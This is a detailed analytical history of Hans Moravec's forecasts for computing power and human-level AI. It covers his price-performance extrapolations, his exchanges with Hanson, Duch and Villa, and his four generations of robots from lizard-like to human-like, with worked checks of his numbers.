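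It is less clear what the 40 years refer to. Counting from 1988, they end in 2028, close to the date for the personal computer, and that projection concerns only hardware. But the publisher describes the book as forecasting human equivalence "in our machines" within forty years, which sounds like a forecast of minds. In the book, Moravec also predicts that in half a century robots will work alongside people, reason far better than they do, and match them in seeing and moving about. That puts capable robots about a decade after cheap hardware. Readers later argued about whether he also meant 2010, his date for the supercomputer, as a date for human-level AI.

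McCarthy read the manuscript for Harvard University Press and recommended publication. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate", and he told the publisher that such projections were already well known. He had argued with Moravec for a decade about whether AI was short of computing power, but he did not dispute the price curve.

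### The 1998 update

For his second book, Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted the MIPS per $1,000 of 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. The rates he gave were:

- From 1900 to 1940, price-performance rose a thousandfold, which works out at one doubling every four years.
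- From 1940 to 1980, it rose a millionfold, or one doubling every two years.
- In the 1980s, it doubled every 18 months.
- In the late 1990s, it doubled every 12 months.

In his commentary, Sandberg tried to fit the data to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. It didn't fit, and he reported that the growth seemed merely faster than exponential.

Moravec attributed the recent acceleration to competition and to the use of computers to design new ones. In the 1980s engineers moved from drafting boards to workstations and automated more and more of the design work. The time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to less than nine months.

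Moravec's tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power would have delayed the $1,000 machine by five to seven years at the older growth rates. Because growth had sped up, he still forecast that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s, and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

Moravec's forecast was a cautious reading of his own data. The iBook's 300 MIPS per $1,000 in 1999 was a little over 18 doublings short of the 100 million MIPS target. Doubling every year would close the gap by about 2017, every 18 months by about 2026, and every two years by about 2036. Moravec also expected chips with more than 100,000 MIPS within a decade. Reaching 100 million MIPS by 2030 would then take ten doublings in about 22 years, close to the old two-year rate. His dates didn't require the pace to quicken further, though he wrote that it might.

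Moravec had to argue that the improvement would continue. Several articles in 1996 had warned that it might end within about a decade, because a new chip factory cost around a billion dollars and transistors would soon be so small that electrons leaked out of them. Moravec had seen similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across. Experienced engineers had then listed many reasons why chips could not shrink much further, including overheating, stray radiation and the wavelength of light. Manufacturers solved these problems, often with methods that had been in research laboratories for years. Moravec expected them to do so again, and named switches that exploit the wave behaviour of single electrons as a likely successor to the transistor. The precedent is a good reason to distrust engineers' predictions of an end, but it doesn't show that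 the next technology will be ready on time, and by the 1990s the details on chips were about 30 times finer, which left less room to shrink.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, asked why the cheap machine had to be a general-purpose computer. He guessed that a reprogrammable chip costing about $20 could replace each of Deep Blue's 256 chess chips. Adding less than $6,000 of chips to a good desktop computer would then give 3 million MIPS for any task suited to the chips. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed. Moravec conceded that special hardware sometimes helps but thought the advantage was often brief. Motorola, for instance, was leaving the hardware modem business because ordinary processors had become fast enough to do the same work in software.

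### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Knowing when powerful hardware will become cheap is little help in predicting AI progress unless a lack of computing power is holding AI back. As evidence that it had been, Moravec pointed out that the machines running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, while computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful.

| Period | Typical AI machine | Approximate price | Power |
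|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec blamed funding for most of this. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States government paid for large computers in case AI suddenly succeeded. Military support shrank as the Vietnam War ended, and in the 1980s more research groups shared a modest budget. He also blamed habit, because many researchers still believed the early machines should have been powerful enough.

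By 1990 AI researchers were using computers so cheap that they had no reason to buy cheaper ones, so further gains began to make their machines faster rather than cheaper. The power available to a single program roughly doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Mobile robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, were driving across the country a decade later.

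Programs for reading printed text followed a similar course. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, running at about 10 MIPS, and looked for parts of letters that programmers had described by hand. Programs running at more than 100 MIPS could learn an unusual typeface from examples. In 1992, Carnegie Mellon's speech program Sphinx II could recognise several thousand words from any English speaker, using a 15-MIPS workstation and special circuits that supplied another 100 MIPS. It had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

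In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS. On a 1-MIPS machine the same run would have taken nearly five years, so few people would have attempted it.

Chess was the closest thing Moravec had to a control group. It escaped the stall because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from hopeless in 1956 to world champion in 1997, while the number of positions they could explore rose ten-million-fold. This is what one would expect if computing power sets the pace, though chess rewards brute-force search more than most tasks do.

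### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson said the paper had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but he asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace of progress. If it was the median researcher's, a funder could speed up progress by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the largest computer available to anyone in AI, Hanson wanted evidence that its power had also stayed flat. He thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, parallel computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

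In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it because the processors spent so long exchanging data. His desktop workstation gave 20 MIPS. Other AI laboratories had similar trouble, he said, and their Connection Machines stood mostly idle. The real supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and all the money spent on AI over several decades would not have bought and maintained one. This is good evidence that the fastest usable computer wasn't much faster than the typical one, at least in robotics.

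Moravec was less convincing about firing researchers. Giving all the equipment to 1 percent of AI sites would have multiplied each one's power by a hundred, but he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that each remaining site would still have ten times as much money, since a tenth of the funding would be shared among a hundredth of the sites. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but he still thought computing power set the pace under the conditions of the time. He expected commercial competition to find the best balance "between faster typewriters and more monkeys".

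Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought those fields needed too much computing. They had chosen problems they believed were limited by how much their programs knew, and they explained their slow progress by the huge amount of knowledge that had to be encoded, a problem that faster computers might not help with.

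Moravec replied that McCarthy and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec agreed that acquiring this knowledge might not speed up along with the hardware.

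Moravec never fully answered the question. He said that larger AI systems would need much more experiment and data gathering than anyone had attempted, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it. He also argued that the amount of trial and error must be manageable, because evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures, and engineers had already made much of the same progress. But 10^18 is an enormous number, and engineers can't assume they will need far fewer experiments.

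Moravec's 1998 paper contained a better reply, his observation that programs of a few hundred thousand bytes were written by hand, while those of tens of millions of bytes learned most of their content from examples. If so, extra computing can turn recordings or pictures into knowledge that nobody has to type in. This weakens Hanson's distinction between fields short of knowledge and fields short of computing. Somebody still has to collect the examples, though, and Sphinx II needed thousands of volunteers as well as 115 MIPS of computing power.

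### Duch's objection

Wlodzislaw Duch doubted that speed and memory would solve AI's classic problems. He thought that little had come of the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese programme of the 1980s that had measured its machines by how many logical inferences they made per second. Duch wrote that speed is only one necessary condition. A program also needs ways to represent complicated knowledge, common sense, space and time, and it may need a body. Programmers knew a suitable structure for chess, but finding one was already much harder for the board game Go, and harder still for everyday thinking.

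Moravec replied that scale mattered much more than most AI researchers thought. He asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence with a brain a thousand times smaller than a person's. AI researchers had been trying to do the human brain's work with a hundred-millionth of its computing power, a far larger gap.

This shows that a program needs enough computing, which Duch had already granted, but not that enough computing produces intelligence. In the 1970s Moravec had put an elephant's brain at about five times human size. If each cubic centimetre of brain does the same amount of computing, an elephant should have about five times a person's computing power. Moravec thought elephants were clever, but he didn't claim they were cleverer than people.

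Moravec's better argument was that vertebrate brains had evolved through small steps, each useful to the animal at the time, so engineers could look for similar steps toward human-level machines and occasionally consult the biological solutions. He also said that the research robots around him plainly performed better as processors improved.

### Firing researchers to buy computers

Moravec kept thinking about Hanson's question about funding, and a few days later he sent a simple model. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, and human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS. The cost of computing halves every year, and at any given time, twice the money buys twice the computing power.

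With 1,000 researchers, the project costs $200 million a year. The workstations must become a million times more powerful, which takes almost exactly 20 doublings, so Moravec put success in year 20. If the first year is year 1, 20 doublings end in year 21, but this shifts every case by the same amount. He then considered firing some researchers and giving their computing to those who remained.

| Researchers left | Computing for each, relative to one workstation | Year of human-level AI |
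|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Moravec's budget calculation redistributes the $100 million a year previously spent on workstations but omits the salaries saved by firing researchers. With those savings included, firing half the researchers would give each of the others three times as much computing rather than twice. The group of 125 could have 15 times as much, and the group of ten almost 200 times as much. The error makes little difference because the date depends on the logarithm of the computing. Rounded up to whole years, the corrected dates are 19, 17 and 13, so only the last one changes.

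Moravec didn't recommend firing anyone. The dates assume that ten people can make in 14 years all the discoveries that 1,000 would have made in 20. He thought they couldn't, because progress depends on many small experiments and a good deal of luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Even if the ten succeeded, their AI would need a computer costing $10 million a year, more than most jobs are worth. The price would take about seven more years to fall to that of an ordinary workstation. That would be year 20 or 21, when the 1,000 researchers would have been finishing anyway.

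Hanson replied that this was only the start of a model. It predicts when the hardware will be ready, but not how many experiments the work requires, what each one costs, or how their number depends on the number of researchers. Economists call such a relation a production function. Without one, the model leads to an absurd conclusion. If adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

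Total computing is the same in all four rows of Moravec's table. A thousand people with one unit each have as much as ten people with a hundred each. Firing researchers helps only if the important experiments are too big for one workstation and the workstations can't be combined. Moravec had told Hanson that he sometimes ran learning programs on a few dozen networked machines for weeks over the holidays. Using the network to control a robot every day was impractical because other users complained that their machines slowed down. But a large group could have run some large learning experiments this way without firing anybody.

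### Why AI had to wait for cheap machines

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because he saw no reason to spend $20 million on one artificial person when millions of real people were available for much less. He thought supercomputers were for physical simulations and other work that cheaper machines couldn't do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, for example when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

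The assumed price of the machine affects his dates more than any other assumption. In *Mind Children*, a $1,000 machine arrives at least 20 years after a $10 million one. At the same rate of progress, a thousandfold error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would have shifted the date by less. His own argument also doesn't require a price anywhere near as low as $1,000. In his model a researcher costs $100,000 a year, so a $100,000 computer that could do the same work would pay for itself within a year or so. In 1978 he had named a year's salary as a price worth waiting for. Raising the limit from $1,000 to $100,000 brings the date forward by almost seven doublings of computing power per dollar, or between 7 and 13 years.

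Moravec did allow for some larger machines. He thought robot makers might train their programs on supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, then copy the finished programs into every robot. If price rises in proportion to power, a manufacturer selling robots with $1,000 computers would train their programs on a $1 million computer. But his dates were for the robot's computer. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the writer Gwern (2026) asks whether Moravec's forecasts gave too little weight to people's willingness to spend. An alternative list on the same page, which Gwern got from a language model, includes the point that the forecasts were mostly based on the price of the computing needed to run a mind, whereas modern AI developers often spend enormous amounts on training.

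David Villa, who joined the commentary after Hanson and Duch, thought $20 million would be well spent on settling whether human-level AI was possible. Serious thinkers such as the physicist Roger Penrose doubted that it was, and governments had spent vastly more on testing theories of particle physics. Villa also saw a practical benefit, because if $20 million paid for a machine close to human-level intelligence, $30 or $40 million might pay for one beyond it, and the resulting machines could design better and cheaper ones.

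Moravec answered that a serious attempt would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that hardly anyone believed it would pay off. He compared AI to atomic physics, which had been an obscure interest with little funding until the bomb made it important to governments. Governments had spent generously in the 1960s on automatic translation and computers to help manage a nuclear war, but the shortage of computing power was so large that even this money could not make up for it.

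He also had a mathematical reason for patience. Computing power grows exponentially with time, while money buys "merely linear increases". Spending ten times as much gains a little over three years if price-performance doubles annually, and spending a thousand times as much gains ten. Moravec preferred to work patiently towards AI "around 2020" than to campaign for a hugely expensive project that might bring it a few years sooner. (That date fits his hardware forecast. In his published robot forecasts, human-level machines come 20 years later.)

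The argument is correct for a single increase in spending but fails if spending keeps growing exponentially. If the largest AI project doubles its budget every year while price-performance also doubles every year, its computing power quadruples annually, which amounts to 20 doublings in 10 years. Villa had argued that spending might grow this way because a project that comes close to human-level intelligence makes the next, larger one easier to justify.

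Moravec expected large sums to come eventually from customers. He told Villa that if companies began selling useful household and factory robots in the following decade, the market would generate more investment than any government programme could. Robots would therefore have to be worth buying long before they were as intelligent as people.

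## 1991 to 1999: four generations of robots, from lizard to human

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected the robot business to start with a basketball-sized "navigation head", a set of cameras and software that companies could attach to forklifts and floor scrubbers they already owned. Income from those machines would help pay for a $1,000 robot vacuum cleaner, then cleaning robots with arms, and eventually universal robots. Universal robots would improve over four generations, each adding a new ability.

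In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec predicted that roboticists would make the fastest progress. Cybernetics researchers had tried to copy nervous systems directly, which was slow because examining a working brain in detail is tedious. AI researchers had reproduced some aspects of rational thought, but he estimated that this was only about a millionth of the problem. Roboticists were giving machines a few abilities at a time, in roughly the order in which animals had evolved them, and could study how animals performed the same tasks.

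### Two versions of the schedule

In 1991 Moravec assigned each generation to a decade, but he gave the computing power only for the lizard-like robot (1,000 MIPS) and for a whole human brain (10 million MIPS). In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) kept the dates and added the missing figures. His 1999 article gives higher figures but dates only the first and last generations.

The dates in between come from his book *Robot*. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of the book for the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, James Case (2000) reported that the generations follow one another "at intervals of perhaps ten years". That puts the mouse-like robot at about 2020 and the monkey-like one at about 2030.

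| Generation | New ability | Dates, 1991 version | MIPS, as filled in by 1993 | Date, 1999 version | MIPS, 1999 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | General-purpose seeing, handling and moving | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 2010 | 5,000 |
| Mouse-like | Learning from experience | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | about 2020 | 100,000 |
| Monkey-like | Simulating the world | 2020–2030 | 1 million | about 2030 | 5 million |
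| Human-like | Reasoning | 2030–2040 | 3 million | 2040 | 100 million |

The 1999 dates fall at the ends of the 1991 ranges. The computing power of the human-like robot rose the most, by a factor of 33. A factor of ten came from Moravec's higher estimate for the brain. The rest came from an inconsistency in the 1993 paper, where he gave a "human-class" robot 3 million MIPS but estimated that a human brain was worth 10 million. He didn't explain the difference. By 1999 the two figures matched. (He raised all four again, and moved the dates back, when Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, returned to the subject.)

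### The lizard-like robot: fixed programs

A universal robot needs a body that can go where people go and pick up what they pick up. In 1991 Moravec thought laboratories already had most of the parts. Hitachi had built a vehicle with five steerable wheels on telescoping legs, which climbed stairs by lifting one wheel at a time. A three-fingered hand at MIT could hold an egg or a bolt. A human-sized mobile robot still weighed several hundred pounds, about a third of which was lead-acid batteries. Moravec expected newer batteries, stronger magnets and composite materials to reduce that to roughly a person's weight.

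Moravec thought the main thing missing was a fast enough computer. In 1993 he said 1,000 MIPS would be just enough for a moving robot to keep a coarse map of its surroundings and steer by it. When the robot stopped, it could use the same computing power to make a fine map of the worktop in front of it, find particular objects and plan how to move its arms. By 1999 he considered 1,000 MIPS enough for a robot with a single job, such as carrying goods or vacuuming, and specified 5,000 for the universal robot.

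The robot's program would be a sequence of steps, each calling on ready-made modules for recognising, grasping or carrying particular things. Supercomputers at the factory would develop these modules by running learning programs under human supervision, but the modules would no longer change once the robot reached its owner. The robot could record a new cleaning route or the location of an object, but it couldn't learn a new skill.

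Moravec's example was a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. He said such a machine would have the brain power of a reptile but "the personality of a washing machine". Its program has it chop the beef in a particular way, and its elbow bangs into something. The program doesn't cover this, so it happens every time. The owner can find the robot another place to work, rearrange the kitchen, give up on Stroganoff or ask the software company for a fix.

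A programmer could add a rule for low cabinets in advance, but kitchens differ in many ways, and every difference that matters would need its own rule. Moravec accepted that lizard-like robots would often work inefficiently or fail. He expected them to sell anyway, because businesses and homes have so much simple physical work that even an inflexible machine could do a useful share of it.

### The mouse-like robot: learning from pain and pleasure

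The mouse-like robot's program has alternatives at each step, such as A1, A2 or A3, then B1, B2 or B3. In the Stroganoff recipe, A1 might be chopping with the right hand and A2 chopping with the left. Other choices could be as small as how to grip a handle or as large as whether to work indoors or outdoors. Each alternative has a weight, a number that represents how desirable it is compared with the others.

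Separate programs, which Moravec called conditioning modules, detect good and bad events. A collision or breakage sets off a "pain" signal, which lowers the weights of the alternatives the robot has just used, while a job done quickly or a well-charged battery sets off a "pleasure" signal, which raises them. The terms describe the signals' effects on the program, which are the same whether or not the robot feels anything.

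Moravec gave no formula for the weights. Suppose, for example, that the robot picks each hand with probability proportional to its weight. The right hand's weight starts at 8 and the left's at 4. A collision halves the weight of the hand in use, and chopping without a collision raises it by a quarter.

| What happens | Right-hand weight | Left-hand weight | Chance of using the right hand next |
|---|---|---|---|
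| Start | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Right hand, collision | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Right hand, collision | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Left hand, no collision | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| Right hand, collision | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Left hand, no collision | 1 | 6.25 | 14% |

After five attempts the robot uses its left hand about six times out of seven. It learns this without any information about why the left hand works better. In a roomier kitchen the same program would have kept using the right hand, so two identical robots would develop different habits in different homes.

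If the conditioning modules responded to the word "good" with pleasure and to "bad" with pain, an owner could also slowly teach the robot new tasks, as people train small mammals. The choice of modules would give the robot something like a character. Moravec noted that if making Stroganoff went badly often enough, the conditioning system might suppress the entire recipe as a side effect.

One weakness of the method's design is that a pain signal lowers the weights of everything the robot did recently, including choices that had nothing to do with the accident. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If the robot took the knife from the drawer with an overhand grip just before its elbow hit the cabinet, the signal also lowers the weight of the overhand grip. Only repeated use of the grip without trouble corrects this.

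The other weakness is the number of combinations. A recipe with ten steps and three alternatives at each can be carried out in 3^10, or 59,049, ways. The robot doesn't have to try them all, because it adjusts each step separately, but it still has to learn by making mistakes with real knives and beef. It also can't go beyond the alternatives a programmer supplied, so if neither hand has room to chop, changing the weights won't help.

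In 1991 Moravec listed neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, among the fads of the 1980s that produced neat demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. Two years later he included them among the mouse-like robot's learning methods, as a faster way to tune behaviour than rewarding and punishing whole alternatives. But in the 1998 exchange with Hanson and others, he still thought that systems specialised for particular situations would work much better in robots. He argued that a robot with a fast processor doesn't have to rely on masses of very slow components, as the brain does.

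### The monkey-like robot: rehearsal in a simulated world

The monkey-like robot makes most of its mistakes in simulation. Its simulator, a program that models the robot and its surroundings, lets it try out a task before it moves. If its elbow hits the cabinet in the simulated kitchen, the conditioning modules lower the weight of the right hand just as they would after a real collision, so the robot already favours its left hand when it starts cooking.

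Moravec divided the knowledge a simulator needs between two kinds of modules. Perception modules identify the objects in the robot's three-dimensional map, such as by recognizing a patch of occupied space as a pan or a cupboard door. Interaction modules predict how each kind of object behaves, such as how likely a certain grip is to lift it. Once the robot has identified everything in view and attached the right predictions, its map becomes a working model of the room.

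He thought engineers would have to build thousands of these models from data collected by working robots, because a full physical simulation of everyday things would still be too much for the computers of 2010. People never notice they have some of this knowledge, such as how hard to turn a tap, what a kitchen cupboard probably contains or when a height is dangerous. By 1999 he expected the job to take thousands of programmers as well as many robots gathering experience.

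The simulator's uses need different amounts of computing. If it runs slightly faster than real time, the robot can see what its next movement will probably do and stop if the result looks bad. Rehearsing a whole job takes far more computing. If Stroganoff takes half an hour to make, a hundred rehearsals at normal speed would take 50 hours, so the simulation has to run many times faster than real time for dinner to be ready the same day. The robot can also use its spare time to replay old jobs with small changes and look for improvements.

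Useful rehearsal depends on an accurate model. If the simulated cabinet is ten centimetres too far to the right, the robot will practise a movement that fails in the real kitchen. Moravec therefore wanted the simulator to follow events around the robot continuously and correct its models whenever they did not match what happened.

In Moravec's 1999 version, the simulator models cultural and psychological facts as well as physics. It includes what a thing is called, what it is for, what it is worth and where it belongs, along with the goals, beliefs, feelings and preferences of people and other robots. These models let the robot learn by imitation. For example, it can watch a person cook, work out what each movement was meant to achieve, and write a program that achieves the same things with its own arms.

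The robot can also explain its actions. In Moravec's example, someone asks it why there are candles on the table. The robot consults its models of the house, the owner and itself, and replies that it put them there because the owner enjoys eating by candlelight and it enjoys making the owner happy. More questions would reveal more of a simple mental life, limited to the people and things in its workplace, which Moravec called "a kind of consciousness".

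In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec told Dike Blair how such a robot might come to describe itself as loving or afraid. A robot that serves a person would need to estimate what makes that person happy and act accordingly. If it saw another robot behaving this way, its psychological models would classify the behaviour as loving. Using the same models, it would also classify its own behaviour as loving. Similarly, a robot that detects danger would slow down, look more carefully or move away, and could then report that it was afraid.

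Moravec thought the robot's answer about the candles would be honest, but his description doesn't guarantee it would be correct. The weights and conditioning modules determine what the robot does, while a separate model of the robot produces the explanation. If that model is wrong, the robot will sincerely give a reason that had no effect on its behaviour. The correction that keeps the model of the kitchen accurate would help less here, because a wrong account of the robot's motives can still predict its movements well.

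### The human-like robot: reasoning joined to the simulator

The monkey-like robot can think about a particular kitchen or owner, but not about kitchens or owners in general. The human-like robot can think about both because its designers have combined the simulator with a powerful reasoning program. Moravec expected that program to develop from theorem provers, which derive conclusions by strict logical steps, and from expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists to problems like medical diagnosis.

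Such programs already existed, but their symbols had no connection to the things they stood for. Moravec's example in 1991 was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of bicycles, diseases or people. Somebody had to examine the patient, type in the symptoms and carry out the treatment. The simulator replaces this person by connecting symbols to the world in both directions. The robot's cameras detect a knife, the simulator records it as an object on the countertop, and the reasoning program receives the sentence "the knife is on the countertop". If the program concludes that the knife should be in the drawer, the simulator can turn that conclusion into movements.

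Philosophers dispute whether meaning in this practical sense amounts to understanding, but it is enough for Moravec's forecast, which concerns what the robot can do.

The simulator also saves the reasoning program a great deal of work. Suppose someone tells the robot that water is running in the bathtub. A program that stores its knowledge only as sentences needs another sentence stating that a filling bathtub will overflow unless somebody turns off the water, and more sentences for sinks, buckets and blocked drains. The robot adds flowing water to its simulated bathtub, runs the simulation forward, predicts a flood and goes to turn off the tap. Moravec pointed out that a few general principles in a simulator can replace an unlimited number of sentences. Researchers on the Cyc project were trying to write the sentences down, and estimated that they would need more than 100 million.

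Moravec compared the combination with a program that IBM researcher Herbert Gelernter wrote in 1959 to prove geometry theorems. A theorem prover can easily waste time trying to prove false statements. Gelernter's program avoided much of this by first checking each statement against a diagram, which it represented as a set of coordinates. It filled in unspecified quantities with random numbers and measured the resulting diagram.

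Suppose the program is testing whether a line from the top of a triangle to the middle of its base always makes two identical triangles. It picks corners at (0, 0), (8, 0) and (3, 6). The two halves of the base are both 4 units long, but the sloping sides are about 6.7 and 7.8, so the two triangles can't be identical. The program rejects the idea without attempting a proof. If it had been testing only triangles with equal sloping sides, the idea would have passed. One example can't prove a general rule, but the program would have had reason to attempt a proof.

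The human-like robot would use its simulator in the same way. It would reject a conclusion that fails in a simulated typical case. It would also notice when something keeps happening in simulation and try to prove that it must always happen. The comparison is good but not exact, because a geometrical diagram is accurate apart from rounding, so one failure refutes a general claim. The robot's simulator is an approximation learned from experience, so a failure might come from a mistake in the model and lead the robot to reject a true conclusion.

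Moravec's description shows how the Stroganoff example would continue, though he didn't carry it this far. The lizard-, mouse- and monkey-like robots start with a recipe that somebody supplied, but the human-like robot can start with a purpose, such as feeding six guests, one of whom can't eat dairy. It can work out that sour cream is dairy, look for a substitute, plan the cooking around the one free burner and test the plan in its simulated kitchen. In 1993 Moravec expected owners to give such robots goals as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot".

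According to Case's account of the book, these robots would probably seem emotionally childlike, but they would reason faster than the people who built them and handle more complicated problems.

### What each robot takes over from the factory

Each robot keeps the abilities of its predecessors. The monkey-like robot's rehearsals work by changing the mouse-like robot's weights, and both depend on the lizard-like robot's ability to see, grasp and move. In the 1993 paper, Moravec added that each new ability would first appear on supercomputers at the factory, and the next generation of robots would have it on board.

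Factory supercomputers with about 100,000 MIPS would train the modules for the lizard-like robot, and the mouse-like robot would then learn for itself. A set of conditioning modules interacts with a robot's programs and surroundings in ways too complex to predict, and testing rough versions on real robots would be slow and dangerous. Factory supercomputers with about 3 million MIPS would therefore test the modules on simulated robots, and the monkey-like robot would carry an improved version of the simulator.

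Moravec expected reasoning to develop the same way, starting from the approach used in Shakey, a robot that researchers at SRI in California built in the late 1960s. Shakey planned its actions with a program called STRIPS, which described the robot's situation and abilities in sentences of symbolic logic and treated the desired result as a theorem to prove. The steps of the proof were the actions the robot had to take. Shakey's computer ran at a fraction of 1 MIPS, and the robot could only manoeuvre around a few large blocks. Moravec thought the idea was sound but needed far more computing power and a much better description of the world. He predicted that by 2025 factory supercomputers with 100 million MIPS would use the same method to turn complicated goals into programs for monkey-like robots.

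His 1993 figures don't quite support these handovers. He described the mouse-like robot's computer as equal to the supercomputers that had trained the lizard-like robot, but he gave the mouse-like robot 30,000 MIPS and the supercomputers 100,000. The monkey-like robot also has a third of the power of the machines whose work it takes over. These gaps are small for such rough estimates. But the human-like robot has only 3 million MIPS to do reasoning for which the factory had 100 million, while also simulating its surroundings. The 1999 version closes this gap by giving the robot 100 million MIPS, although Moravec raised the figure because of his new estimate for the brain.

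### Why reasoning came last

Moravec put reasoning last in his sequence, although it was the first thing AI researchers had made computers do. His main reason was that reasoning programs work from small amounts of clear, correct information, while a camera produces enormous amounts that are full of errors. Researchers could connect the two only by having people prepare the information or by keeping the robot's world very simple, as Shakey's builders did. A robot with a good simulator has already turned its camera images into an orderly list of objects, positions and events, which a reasoning program can use.

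He also thought roboticists would not need to develop the reasoning themselves, because conventional AI researchers would keep improving it in the meantime. Their programs already matched people in some narrow areas, and in 40 years they would have computers a million times faster. Moravec expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" by the time robots were ready for them, so the human-like robot would be weakest in the abilities that took longest to build.

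Moravec's argument is strong for a robot that has to cook dinner but weaker for intelligence in general. It shows that a reasoning program needs organised knowledge about the world, but not that the knowledge has to come from robots. The Cyc researchers were trying to supply it by hand, though Moravec doubted that existing computers could handle that many facts, because each new one can interact with all the others. In 1993 he wrote that simulators tuned by working robots would prove so useful that ordinary computer programs would adopt them, and that the distinction between robot controllers and pure reasoning programs would gradually disappear.

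### What the animal names mean

Naming a generation after an animal means that the robot's computer has about as much power as the animal's brain, according to the retina estimate, and that the robot's behaviour is broadly of the same kind. The lizard robot acts on instinct, the mouse learns from reward and punishment, the monkey imagines what will happen, and the human thinks in general terms. Case reports that the book also linked each generation to the enlargement of a different part of the brain in evolution: the brain stem, the cerebellum, the midbrain and finally the cerebrum. That correspondence is loose, since lizards already have all four.

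The comparisons of computing power are also loose. In *Universal Robots*, Moravec (1998) described a vacuum cleaner with a 1,000-MIPS computer whose sense of space would be comparable to a very small lizard's. He had called the same computing power reptilian in 1991, and in 1999 he compared it to a guppy's. In his 2000 essay he rated a gram of brain at about 50,000 MIPS. By that measure a goldfish's 0.1-gram brain equals 5,000 MIPS, the figure he gave the lizard-like robot, and a mouse's brain, at about 0.4 grams, equals 20,000 MIPS. The 100,000 MIPS he gave the mouse-like robot would suit a rat better, though a fivefold error hardly matters to a forecast that covers half a century.

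Moravec had compared robots to living things before he based the comparison on computing power. Around 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built small machines, which he called tortoises, with one light sensor and two vacuum tubes each. They circled a lighted hutch and went inside to recharge when their batteries ran low. Moravec likened their behaviour to that of bacteria. The Hopkins Beast, a machine from the early 1960s, patrolled white corridors using sonar and plugged itself into wall sockets by feel. Moravec compared it to a paramecium, a single-celled animal that hunts bacteria. Neither machine had a computer, so he must have been judging them by how complex their behaviour was.

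Each robot could lack some skills of the animal it was named after and have others that the animal lacks. The lizard-like robot could take out the garbage, and in the 1993 version it could also read printed text, speak in sentences and communicate over wireless networks. The names also don't imply that engineers had copied the animals' brains, an approach Moravec had rejected as too slow. Nor are they a reliable guide to what the animals can do. Real lizards and much simpler animals, including honeybees, can learn from reward and punishment. Moravec held this ability back until the mouse-like robot because he expected the lizard-like robot's programs to use all its computing power on seeing, moving and handling things.

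A robot also has to be more dependable than the animal it resembles. Moths circle streetlights, ants lose broken scent trails, and insects constantly take fatal risks, but their species survive because there are so many of them. Moravec's customers sent back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. By his account, a robot had to work for six months before they would forgive it a mistake.

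## Why the generations were a decade apart, and how the dates slipped by 2003

Moravec put about ten years between one robot generation and the next, although each needed only 20 to 50 times as much computing power as the one before. By his figures, computing power per dollar was doubling every year in the late 1990s. At that rate, it would grow about 1,000-fold in a decade. If computing power had been the only limit, a mouse-like robot would have followed the lizard-like one within four or five years.

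### The spacing that hardware alone would give

In the 1999 schedule, the lizard-like robot of 2010 has 5,000 MIPS and the human-like robot of 2040 has 100 million, which is 20,000 times as much. Computers have to double in power about 14.3 times to increase that much. At one doubling a year, this takes a little over 14 years, which would put the human-like robot in about 2024. Moravec's 30-year gap works out to one doubling every 2.1 years.

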